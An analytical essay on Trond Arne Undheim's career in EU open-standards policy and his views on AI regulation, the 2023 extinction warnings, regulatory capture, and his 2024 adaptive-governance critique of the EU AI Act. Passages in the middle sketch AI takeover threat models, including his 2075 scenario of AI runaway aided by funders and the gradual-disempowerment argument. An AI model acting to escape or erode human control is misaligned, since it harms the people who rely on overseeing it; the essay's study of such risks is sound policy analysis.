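# Trond Arne Undheim on AI governance and regulation

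## His background in government, industry and open standards before ChatGPT

Trond Arne Undheim is a Norwegian futurist, author and podcast host who has worked on technology policy in government, at a large software company and at American universities. He trained as a social scientist and earned his doctorate at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. According to ERE's contributor profile, *Trond Arne Undheim*, he was a national expert on e-government (the use of computers to deliver public services) at the European Commission, the EU's executive. National experts are officials on loan to the Commission, usually from a national administration.

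He has also been an executive at Oracle, the American maker of databases and business software, where he worked by October 2008 and was still employed in December 2010. He was the first director of MIT Startup Exchange, which introduces start-ups with MIT roots to large companies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted him among its experts by May 2021, and its profile *Trond Undheim* lists him as a former nonresident senior fellow. According to Babson College's *Trond Undheim, PhD*, he was a research scholar at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and now heads an institute for technology and entrepreneurship at Babson.

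Undheim's profile at Stanford's CISAC describes his doctorate as being on the future of work and artificial intelligence. In 2008 he mentioned in passing that his thesis, *What the Net Can't Do*, dealt with the impossibility of simulating presence. The two descriptions may well be compatible, but the title is about the internet, and the thesis is weak evidence that he is a long-standing AI specialist. He came to AI regulation mainly with experience of how rules for software are made.

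### How Europe makes standards, and why companies fight over them

A standard is an agreed technical specification, such as the dimensions of a plug or the layout of an electronic invoice. Shared standards are the usual route to interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to exchange and use each other's data. The three official European standards bodies are CEN, which covers most subjects, CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC consist of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send delegates to technical committees. Experts on these committees, most of them company employees, draft a text, and the national bodies collect comments on it and vote. ETSI also admits companies directly as members.

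Some of these standards have indirect legal force. Since 1985, much EU product law has set only general requirements, such as that a toy must not endanger a child, and left the technical detail to the standards bodies. The Commission formally asks these bodies to write a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but proving compliance another way tends to cost more and leave more legal doubt, so in practice the standard often determines what the law requires.

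Companies therefore have good reason to sit on the committees. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. In standards work it can happen without bribery, because the people with the travel budget and the technical knowledge mostly work for large firms. A European Commission staff paper (2011) listed the under-representation of small firms and civil-society groups among the system's main problems, along with the slow production of standards the Commission had requested. The Commission again targeted governance in the reform strategy it presented in February 2022, which the law firm Bird & Bird summarises in *Commission unveils its new Standardisation Strategy*.

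Software gives companies further reasons to lobby. A ministry that has stored ten years of documents in a format only one company's programs read properly cannot easily change supplier. If a standard includes a patented technique and the owner charges for each copy, a commercial vendor can pass the fee on to its customers, but a free-software project that gives its copies away has nobody to charge. People have therefore long disagreed over whether an "open" standard must be royalty-free or can carry "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" licence fees. The dispute continues in the Open Source Initiative's *Standards and the presumption of conformity*, which addresses whether harmonised standards, on which the law itself relies, should contain royalty-bearing patents.

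The EU's main text on the matter was the European Interoperability Framework, which guided public administrations on making their systems work together. In *European Interoperability Framework 2.0* (2010), John Gøtze compared the 2004 version, which he had helped write while working for the Danish government, with the December 2010 replacement. The new version used the term "open specifications" instead of open standards, accepted licence fees, and let administrations choose something less open if the open option did not meet their "functional interoperability needs". Gøtze thought an official could use that phrase to justify making everyone buy Word 2010.

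Gøtze had seen such a fight at home in Denmark, which planned to make a set of open standards mandatory in its public sector from 1 January 2008. Politicians then argued over whether to require only the OpenDocument format or also accept Microsoft's rival format. One report put the cost of choosing OpenDocument at 180 million kroner, a figure Gøtze plainly did not believe.

### The Oracle years

Undheim entered this dispute as an employee of Oracle, a vendor whose products had to work with other companies' systems. In 2010 he was its director of standards strategy and policy, the kind of job that consists largely of persuading officials and committees and is in effect lobbying. He had left government not long before. The library entry for *The Momentum of Open Standards* (2008), which he wrote with Jochen Friedrich of IBM Europe, gives his affiliation as "National Expert eGovernment, Oracle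 Corporation", apparently combining his government and Oracle posts. They argued that stand-alone software was becoming rare, and that governments, industry and the third sector all needed products from different vendors to work together.

In October 2008, Undheim published a blog post, *Does an Invite-only Event Make e-business Standards Visible?*, with the usual disclaimer that the views were not necessarily Oracle's. It describes a conference in Geneva where the main international standards bodies discussed how to make standards for electronic business more widely available. About fifty invited people sat in a room for three hundred. Ninety percent were men, many with grey or white beards. Undheim could not see how a closed meeting would spread anything, and he noticed that when the speakers said "end users" they meant industry, not consumers. He liked a Dutch project that had built a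 common data model for financial reporting, so that companies and government could carry out reporting rules with less paperwork, and called it the first tangible thing he had heard.

Standards bodies charged for copies of their standards, which kept readers away. In the part of the post most relevant to regulation, Undheim considered other ways to fund these bodies but did not choose one. Government could pay, but he doubted that anyone wanted it to decide on standards that "essentially should be driven by the whole market". Sponsors would set conditions. Members could pay subscriptions, though large companies would then have to cover most of the cost.

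He also did not follow through the consequences of the last option. Companies that pay most of a standards body's costs will expect a matching say in what it produces, which is how capture ordinarily happens. By his own description, "the whole market" was not in the room in Geneva. In the post he is impatient with closed clubs of insiders but wary of handing their work to the state, and he does not settle who should do it instead. He also doubted that the existing bodies would reform. Writing as "a former sociologist", he said that people create institutions and then cannot get rid of them, because there are mortgages at stake and a familiar corner for the umbrella. He called this institutional isomorphism, after the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, although their term properly describes how organisations in the same field grow alike.

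Two years later he assessed the revised Interoperability Framework. Gøtze collected the reactions. The technology writer Glyn Moody called the text a victory for "powerful and well-funded lobbyists". FFII (2010), a group that campaigns against software patents, complained that lobbying had weakened it, and even a Red Hat executive who broadly welcomed it blamed "vested proprietary technology interests" for its muddled passages. Undheim found it "pretty impressive", given the controversy, delays and lobbying, and scored it like a wine, at 85 to 88 out of 100, subject to closer analysis and to how governments carried it out. His employer's interest is easier to see here, because OpenForum Europe, a trade group that welcomed the framework for its focus on open technical standards, counted Google, Red Hat and Oracle among its members, as Silicon UK reported.

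None of this makes his verdict insincere. Karsten Gerloff, writing from the free-software side, also thought the new framework went generally in the right direction, generous get-out clauses and all. But Undheim took lobbying as a fixed condition of rule-making, like the weather, and graded the result against what was achievable. His critics graded it against the text of 2004 and saw something close to capture. Both habits of judgment are defensible, and a reader of his later work on AI should know which one is his. Having worked for a public authority and for a company with a stake in its rules, he knows how a compromise text comes about. He is also likely to be more at ease than an outsider with industry helping to write it. (His Commission job was in public-sector computing, so "regulator" fits him only loosely.)

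European law on standards changed in these years. Much of the internet runs on specifications from consortia outside the official system, such as the W3C for the web and the IETF for internet protocols, and European public bodies could not refer to them when they bought software. In June 2011 the Commission proposed to change this. ECIS (2012), an industry association, explained that the Commission would recognise such specifications case by case, with advice from a platform of interested parties. The result was Regulation 1025/2012, which the European Commission (2023) describes as the comprehensive legal framework for its standards policy. Relations between Brussels and the consortia remained awkward. When the Commission consulted on a revision, the Internet Architecture Board (2025), a committee of the IETF, left most of the questionnaire blank because the questions were for European organisations.

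### The AI Act and his early remarks on AI

This machinery of requests, committees and presumptions now serves the EU AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk, and duties grow with the risk:

- A short list of practices is illegal, among them social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves.
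- High-risk uses, such as AI in medical devices, hiring, credit scoring or border control, are legal under conditions. The provider must manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and assess the system's conformity before selling it.
- Some systems carry duties of openness only. A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
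- Most other uses, spam filters for example, carry no special duties.

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Lawmakers later added a separate set of rules for them. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

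The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still general. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and leaves it largely to harmonised standards to define what that means for a given system. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, whose participants include an Oracle employee, drafts these standards. Undheim's earlier questions about who pays for standards and who helps write them therefore apply to AI with little change.

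In November 2020, before the Commission made its proposal, Undheim interviewed Lord Clement-Jones, former chair of the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, for *The Future of AI in Government* (2020), an episode of his podcast Futurized. In the episode notes, he concluded that AI carried crucial risks and opportunities that governments had to resolve within the decade, even if adoption turned out slower than some industry visionaries predicted. He wrote that "the existing governance frameworks around the world are not enough" and that government needed a new approach to algorithmic decision-making. Data trusts, in which trustees look after data on behalf of the people it concerns, might be an important part of that approach, he wrote.

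This is one paragraph under a podcast episode, and it lacks the detail a regulator would need. The remark about algorithmic decisions may concern the state's own use of algorithms as much as it concerns the conduct of companies, and he did not say what should happen to a firm whose system does harm. Still, it shows that two years before ChatGPT he already thought existing governance fell short and that governments should fix it, so it would be wrong to describe him as a free-market enthusiast whom ChatGPT converted to regulation.

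His 2021 book *Future Tech* treats regulation more broadly. It presents policy as one of five forces of disruption, alongside technology, business models, social dynamics and the environment. The policy chapter, listed by the publisher Kogan Page as "Policy and regulation moderate market conditions", opens with five roles that governments play. AI is among the five technologies he thought mattered most. In the introduction, he discusses the sociologist Max Weber's fear that modern rationality would end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy, and agrees that some governments "attempt to control individuals to an unnecessary degree". This is a mild liberal worry about state power over individuals and doesn't amount to a case against rules for companies.

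His other remark from this period came in May 2021, when he interviewed David Bray of the Atlantic Council about a report on technology and geopolitics. The Council posted a notice of the conversation, *GeoTech Director Dr. David Bray describes the “GeoTech Decade” ahead* (2021), but Undheim's own opinion is in the notes to Futurized's *The Geotech Decade* (2021). He was most pleased that the report addressed innovators and entrepreneurs as much as governments and policymakers. He thought governance would require this as the decade went on, because "the shapers of tomorrow are not the shapers of yesterday". The Commission had published its proposal for the AI Act five weeks earlier, but Undheim did not mention it. Nor did he say in either of his podcast notes whether a law should sort AI by risk, the design he would criticise in 2024.

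## His response to ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter.

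Undheim, by then a risk researcher at Stanford, responded in two podcast interviews. The main one appeared on DataFramed, a data science podcast, on 2 October 2023. The other, *Shall we play a game?* on the Redefining Society and Technology Podcast, seems to date from that summer, since the host mentions the Hollywood actors' and writers' strikes. AI regulation was otherwise a side subject for him that year. His own podcast, Futurized, covered carbon removal, doughnut economics and quantum computing, and his speakers' bureau says his Forbes column is about manufacturing.

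### Why he did not join the alarm

On DataFramed he granted that AI could become a very serious risk, but he called the alarm of 2023 "overblown" and badly timed. In the summer interview he said that futurists have to choose between starting from science and just painting pictures, and he put much of the AI debate in the second category. He thought the subject was serious and needed regulators' attention, but he could not accept that everyone had to pause in that particular year. "I just don't see how we could get to that level of certainty," he said, and for that reason he never signed the letter.

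The letter's claims were less certain than he made them sound. It argued that developers should build more powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. This precautionary argument depends on whether the chance of a catastrophe is large enough to justify six months' delay, not on when one would happen. To answer it, Undheim had to show that the chance was negligible, or that a pause would do too much harm or fail. On DataFramed he addressed whether a pause would work, saying that nobody can stop the technology, although it can be regulated. This is his better objection, because a voluntary pause restrains only the laboratories that observe it, and no major laboratory did.

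In the Redefining Society and Technology Podcast interview, Undheim argued for slowing the economy and technology over time through checks and balances, regulatory oversight and standards. "Not a pause," he added, "but just a little bit more control". A managed slowdown of the whole economy is a far larger demand than a six-month halt at a few laboratories, and it faces the same difficulty of getting competitors to comply.

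Undheim worried that if people did not get a grip on AI, it would gradually end up in so many processes that "at some point we don't have a choice anymore", because removing it would mean shutting down society. He distinguished this from an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and said he did not fear that a computer would take over the world. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues later developed a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, because voting and consumer choice become weaker controls. But they class this slow loss as an existential risk. If they are right, the process Undheim described is one way the disaster he was playing down could happen.

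His worry is also hard to reconcile with his complaint about timing. If AI becomes impossible to remove once enough institutions depend on it, the time to act is before then, while the danger still looks remote. He could reply that early talk of extinction is different from early oversight and draws attention away from it. He did say that while people debated how to stop AI, business was carrying on as usual and policymakers might not be equipped to control the technology.

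Much of the disagreement is about dates. In the same interview he placed "real AI risk" at about 2050. The scenarios he wrote for his Stanford study, presented in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075*, follow a similar timeline. In the AI scenario, systems lack general intelligence for the first few decades after 2025, and things change abruptly only around 2050. Social groups that financed the systems and agree with their apparent aims make the runaway possible, in what the scenario calls a "hybrid collaboration". Including these groups is shrewd because it makes AI risk partly a matter of who owns and funds the systems, which regulators know how to investigate. The timeline has aged less well. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks how the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people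 at most intellectual work, might go very badly within "the next decade or so". A scenario is not a forecast, as Undheim insists, but anyone who expects general AI by the early 2030s will find the 2023 warnings much less premature than he did.

He made two forecasts on DataFramed that can now be checked. One was that the algorithms safety researchers were studying might be irrelevant within three years, by October 2026. They are still relevant, because the leading systems are large language models descended from those that researchers were examining when he spoke, and work on how such models represent information or respond to human feedback still applies to them. Some of the tests of 2023 are obsolete, because developers now train their models much more heavily by trial and reward, and run them as agents that carry out long tasks. He hedged his forecast with "might", but the practical advice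 it implies, to wait for the technology to settle, would have been poor.

The other was that people who warned too early would use up their credibility. Some governments did lose interest for a while. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the same month that the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The best-known individuals kept their credibility, even where they lost influence on policy. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the letter and the statement, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, which some thirty countries backed. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and kept warning about them.

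### Agendas and capture

Undheim's sharpest charge on DataFramed was that those raising the alarm had agendas and wanted to capture the rules just as their products were coming out. A company with a successful product and a large legal department can do this by telling legislators that the technology is dangerous. The legislators respond with licences, audits and reporting duties, on which the company advises them, and a smaller rival then has to bear the same costs with a fraction of the revenue. Undheim had been on both sides of such bargaining, as an official and at Oracle.

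OpenAI's conduct at the time was evidence for this. It called for regulation in general while resisting a particular regulation, as one would expect of a firm trying to shape the rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The following month Time published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

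The charge fits the March letter less well. A pause would have stopped the leading laboratories from training their next products, and their chief executives did not sign. Elon Musk did, and he may have had a motive too, since he had just founded an AI company that would benefit if the leaders were delayed. But many who raised the alarm had no commercial motive. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, heads a Dutch software firm that aims to give people more control over their data, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him. He had spent several years reading about AI safety before he began lobbying in 2023. It is hard to see how he would gain from a licensing scheme for giant models.

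Vijay Pande, a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was on the other side of the debate and had a financial stake in the outcome, just as Altman did. He argued in Fortune in June 2023 that fears about AI were new versions of old problems and no reason to bring down "the regulatory hammer" (Pande, 2023). If interests discredit an argument, the public would have to dismiss both men's arguments and would have no one to believe.

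A motive for regulatory capture therefore does not prove that a warning is false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. The best reply on Undheim's behalf is that most people could not check the warnings and accepted them on the authority of the signatories. When people rely on someone's word for a claim, they are right to give it less weight if that person stands to gain from it. They should then look to people without that interest, though in 2023 those people disagreed with one another. Suspicion of motive is a good reason to examine the proposed remedy, because a person may be right about a danger and still propose the rule that suits his company.

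### How AI companies lobbied in 2025 and 2026

Most of the companies' later political spending suggests that they did not want early regulation. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and rose again in 2025. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund favoured a single national framework over separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of advanced models. Meta also set up political funds.

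Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company trying to shut out small rivals would not choose it. Anthropic already published safety plans, though, so a sceptic can say the law changed little for it.

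Undheim's forecast was right about some of what firms said in 2023 but mostly wrong about what they paid for afterwards. The broader suspicion behind it holds up better, since a company can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or by moving them to a level of government where it expects to do well. But an idea that broad fits both firms that support a law and firms that oppose it, so no behaviour could count against it. To be useful, it has to be applied to one rule at a time, by asking who would bear that rule's costs and who would avoid them.

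### Vendors as governments

If nobody can stop the technology, someone must be accountable for it. Undheim said on DataFramed that a vendor whose product affects millions of people is already a de facto government and must be accountable as one. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a change to a widely used chatbot can alter overnight what millions of people read about their health or taxes, and few legislatures can act that fast.

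It is less clear what accountability of this kind would involve. Citizens can vote a government out, challenge its decisions in court and often demand its documents. A chatbot's users can cancel a subscription, but that doesn't help someone whose employer or hospital chose the product. The EU's AI Act has since imposed one modest duty of this kind, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of the duty is legally uncertain and depends on one definition. The provider must also report to an official rather than to the people its product has harmed, which is closer to how the law treats a maker of medicines than to how it treats a government ministry.

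Undheim does not idealise governments either. He grew up in Scandinavia, where people trust the state, but told the Redefining Society and Technology Podcast he was slowly learning that the truth lay somewhere in between. He said even good governments have an interest in their own survival, and "there are no pure actors in this game". Treating vendors as governments gives the public a second powerful body to monitor, and his approach still needs someone to do the monitoring.

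On DataFramed, he also said that systems should be explainable, transparent and verifiable. These terms usually mean that people can learn why a system produced a given output, that its maker is open about how it was built, and that outsiders can check the maker's claims. Explainability is the hardest requirement for language models to meet, because even their developers cannot fully trace why a model produced a particular sentence. A strict rule would therefore have banned ChatGPT, while a lax one would let a firm pass off a plausible story as an explanation. He also wanted continuing education for regulators, which is sensible as long as the firms they regulate do not supply all the teachers. He returned to remedies for regulatory capture in a 2024 paper with Anka Reuel.

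He wanted some AI models to be open and others closed. Anyone can download and alter an open model, which spreads power and lets outsiders inspect it. A closed model stays under the control of one company, of the kind he calls a de facto government. Deciding which models should be open is harder than defending a mixture, and a company can open a closed model later but can never recall an open one. He returned to the subject in March 2024, when he and the researcher Elizabeth Seger discussed on Futurized whether developers should release the most advanced AI to the public.

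### One framework or three regions

Undheim said on DataFramed that a global framework for AI would be ideal, but he expected three regional systems, in the EU, the US and China, which would align some of their principles within about ten years. In the summer interview he sounded more supportive of regional systems for their own sake. He called it "craziness" to gather the world's health data in one place and suggested splitting the internet and its databases into regionally controlled systems. He said a single global store would be like "serving civilization on a platter" if it fell to a rogue state, a terrorist group or an advanced AI.

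This draws on his work on cascading risk, in which harm spreads from one system to others so that no single cause explains the outcome. A pandemic, for example, may absorb the money and attention that a government needed for a failing power grid, and the blackout then cripples the hospitals. Studying each danger separately misses such chains. Undheim (2023) described his Stanford study of them in *Scenarios 2075*. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a later paper from the same research programme, projects 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075 to explore how shocks might multiply one another's effects. He also turned the idea into a board game for his students, in which players try to solve crises in the few surviving cities. Any crisis they fail to solve becomes global, and the world ends if more than seven are global at once. The design lesson is that a problem should stay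 where it starts, so he distrusts any system that everyone shares.

A global framework looks like such a system. The obvious defence is that countries can share rules without sharing machines. A treaty could even require that separation, by obliging each region to keep its own health records and to be able to disconnect a failing AI system. This defence fits Undheim's background in standards, since an agreed data format lets separate databases exchange what they need without merging. In the summer interview, he named standardisation as a safer foundation for society.

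The defence works only up to a point. If every region relies on the same safety test and the test has a flaw, the same dangerous product passes everywhere. Regional laws also do little to contain a failure if hospitals in Europe and America run the same company's model, since one faulty update reaches them all. Real separation would require different suppliers, which costs more and gives up some of the interoperability he spent years promoting. It would also put more organisations in charge of powerful AI, any of which could misuse it or lose control of it. Windows on Theory describes this as a trade-off between control and distribution, in which a measure that makes one bad outcome less likely can make another more likely. Undheim's two wishes are compatible, then, but he would have to say how much added risk of misuse or loss of control he would accept to reduce the risk of a shared failure.

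His ten-year forecast of alignment runs until 2033, so it is too early to judge. The first sign of alignment came in November 2023, a month after the interview appeared, when the EU, the US and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration. It recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but was not binding. Binding law has stayed regional. China's rules on generative AI had already taken effect in August 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, while the US has relied heavily on individual states. His focus on three blocs may also be too narrow. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Cues* reported in November 2026 that Brazil was building regulatory institutions before it had legislation in place, while Peru was working out how to make its AI law effective in practice.

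## The 2024 case for adaptive governance and against the design of the EU AI Act

In 2023 Undheim wanted regulators to control a technology that he thought nobody could stop, but he said little about how they should write the rules. He gave a fuller answer in June 2024 in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, which he wrote as an equal author with Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford. Reuel and Undheim (2024) argue that governments should pass binding rules for AI and then keep revising them as the technology changes.

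They think generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, differs from earlier AI in ways that matter to lawmakers. It spread quickly because anyone can use it without technical training. Building the largest models costs so much that universities struggle to do such research or to examine the companies' work, and expert knowledge can be out of date within months. Regulators therefore have to get most of their advice from the companies that sell the systems, and that advice soon goes out of date too. Some harms also depend on the setting, since an invented fact matters more in a clinic than in a game. But the same model may be used in both, so a single flaw can affect many industries at once.

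Reuel and Undheim write that lawmakers often pass a law and then leave it alone for five to ten years, or for good. The result is the pacing problem, a term they take from a 2019 article by Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant for the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the law does. Reuel and Undheim call the usual approach traditional governance, which is slow and static and involves few actors, while adaptive governance is fast and dynamic and involves many.

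Adaptive governance comes from environmental policy, where researchers developed it after earlier management regimes failed to protect ecosystems. In a fishery, for example, the authorities set a catch limit, count the fish and change the limit the next year if the stock has fallen. Fishermen take part because they know things that officials do not. Reuel and Undheim add practices from agile software development, in which programmers release a small change, see how it works and revise it.

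AI regulators, though, lack the kind of number that guides a fishery manager's decisions. Reuel and Undheim concede that nobody yet knows which measures work for generative AI. A regulator who cannot measure a rule's effect will learn little by changing it often. Reuel and Undheim count the public-health response to COVID-19 among the successes of adaptive governance, although in many countries the rules changed so often that people lost track of them.

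Under the adaptive governance Reuel and Undheim propose, governments would mandate minimum safety standards based on current knowledge and improve them as knowledge grows. They do not think soft law is enough, though guidelines and codes of conduct can test ideas that later become binding.

### Who would do what

The framework has five actors: government, industry, academia, civil society and citizens. All of them share six activities. They share best practices, collaborate, use what they learn, monitor how well the rules work, inform one another and adapt. Five more activities belong to particular actors:

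- Financing falls to government, industry and civil society.
- Anticipating change falls to government and industry, joined by civil society in the paper's text but by academia in its table.
- Challenging the system falls to academia and civil society, and in one passage to citizens as well.
- Training falls to everyone except citizens.
- Innovating falls to industry and academia.

It is odd that Undheim, a futurist, did not correct the slip over anticipation. Anticipating includes drawing up the scenarios that later rules would address, so it matters in practice whether campaign groups take part.

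A larger difficulty is that Reuel and Undheim describe government as a facilitator and convenor and "not as the ultimate judge", which is hard to reconcile with binding rules. If a company and a charity disagree about whether a model meets the minimum standard, someone has to decide, and someone has to fine the company if it loses. They treat the five actors as equally important by default, but a citizen with a complaint and a company with a legal department will not have equal influence unless an authority ensures it.

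The duties for industry are more definite. A company with AI at the core of its business should have at least one board member who represents responsible AI and has the reporting tools to monitor it, though the authors leave open whether the law should require this. Chief risk officers should become more senior and belong to a national network. Companies should also have to answer cross-industry surveys about risk, because the surveys are of little use if the firms with the most to hide can ignore them.

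The EU has since taken some steps in this direction. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has providers allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these measures reflect practice in other safety-critical industries, and the people responsible must also get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This is a stronger design than one seat on the board, because other directors can outvote a single member, and a risk officer who both manages a risk and provides assurance about it is assessing their own work.

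### Committees, registers and three per cent of investment

Wallach and Marchant had proposed coordinating committees outside government that would include officials, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Reuel and Undheim would put the committees inside government. Permanent officials would follow AI and invite outside experts to review the technology and the rules at regular intervals. The first AI law would either create a shorter procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations or set dates for revisions led by the committees. Governments could begin with a few pilot measures instead of making everything adaptive at once.

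A committee inside government has more power and a minister can answer for it, but one outside is freer to tell the minister that he is wrong. The shortened procedure gives interest groups more reason to try to capture the committee, because its advice would quickly become law, and Reuel and Undheim do not explain who would choose the experts. Standards committees can also be captured.

They also want organisations to register AI incidents and AI development in central databases, so that officials can see where the technology is heading. The European Commission's later difficulty classifying incidents supports this proposal. For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that relies mostly on media coverage. The summaries were often too short to show whether the AI Act covered a case, so the Commission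 gave rough proportions instead of exact figures.

Reuel and Undheim's boldest proposal is to require that a share of AI investment, "for example three percent", go to governance and safety. They cite a forecast that worldwide AI investment would approach $200 billion by 2025. Three percent of that is about $6 billion.

Their comparison with national research spending in the United States, which was 3.40% of GDP, does not justify the figure. The American ratio measures what companies, universities and the state spent on research of every kind, and nobody set it as the amount needed for safety. It is also a share of the whole economy, whereas theirs is a share of investment in a single technology, much of which is already research. They also write that research on governance needs as much attention as AI development, which would imply a far larger share than 3%.

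One advantage of a percentage over a fixed budget is that it rises with the investment that creates the risk. But a government would still have to define safety spending, or companies would count their content filters and compliance lawyers. Three per cent is best read as a starting point for negotiation, and a better way to set the sum would be to estimate the cost of the work, beginning with the inspectors, tests and computing time that a regulator needs.

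### Two criticisms of the AI Act

Reuel and Undheim present the EU AI Act as a likely case study in regulating a fast-changing technology by traditional means. Their first criticism is that general-purpose models fitted none of the original risk categories because they have no fixed use, so lawmakers had to add rules for them midway. This was possible only because the Act was still being negotiated. Reuel and Undheim argue that if these models had become popular after the law passed, the Act might have been largely ineffective at regulating them.

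The history is right, and the point about design is good. The argument is weaker where it assumes that a law is fixed once it has passed, an assumption the EU would disprove within two years.

Their second criticism concerns the threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. They thought the number sensible in 2024, but argued that better algorithms might produce equally capable models with much less computation, and that companies might split a model into several products that each stay just under the limit. They wrote that the law had no provisions to update or revisit the figure.

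They also wrongly described the threshold as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. The Act counts all the operations used to train a model, however long training takes. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would together reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. No computer performs 10^25 operations in one second, so a threshold defined that way would not have applied to any model.

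The claim that nobody can update the figure is also mistaken. Under Article 51(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This is almost exactly the clause that Reuel and Undheim wanted. The Commission would use a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power granted by the law. The measure takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The paper cites documents from 2023 for its account of the Act, before the text was final, which may explain the mistake.

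The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria are in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, and include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the quality or size of its training data. The Commission also lists the number of users and a model's access to tools. As the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. These provisions make splitting a model to stay under the threshold less attractive, and splitting also gives up the capability that the extra training would have added.

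Only a complaint about timing still stands. The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the Act's schedule of reviews. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but that review does not cover the compute threshold. A report on the whole Act is due by August 2029. Until then the Commission decides when an update is "necessary", and it has no deadline for deciding.

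The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed the matter among its priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now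 inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover, so an outdated threshold can now expose providers to fines.

The pressure has also come from the opposite direction to the one Reuel and Undheim expected. They feared that dangerous models would slip under the threshold, which would be a reason to lower it or add other tests. France and Germany complained that it would catch too many models. Which side is right depends on the threshold's purpose. The European Commission wants it to single out the most advanced models of the day, which requires raising it as the field advances. If the purpose is to catch every model able to do serious harm, the threshold should stay the same or fall, because last year's model is no safer when a better one appears. The paper does not address this question,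 and a procedure for revising the threshold does not settle it.

### The digital omnibus as a test

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. The EU can therefore revise an AI law quickly after passing it, but it is less clear whether it revised this one because it had learned something.

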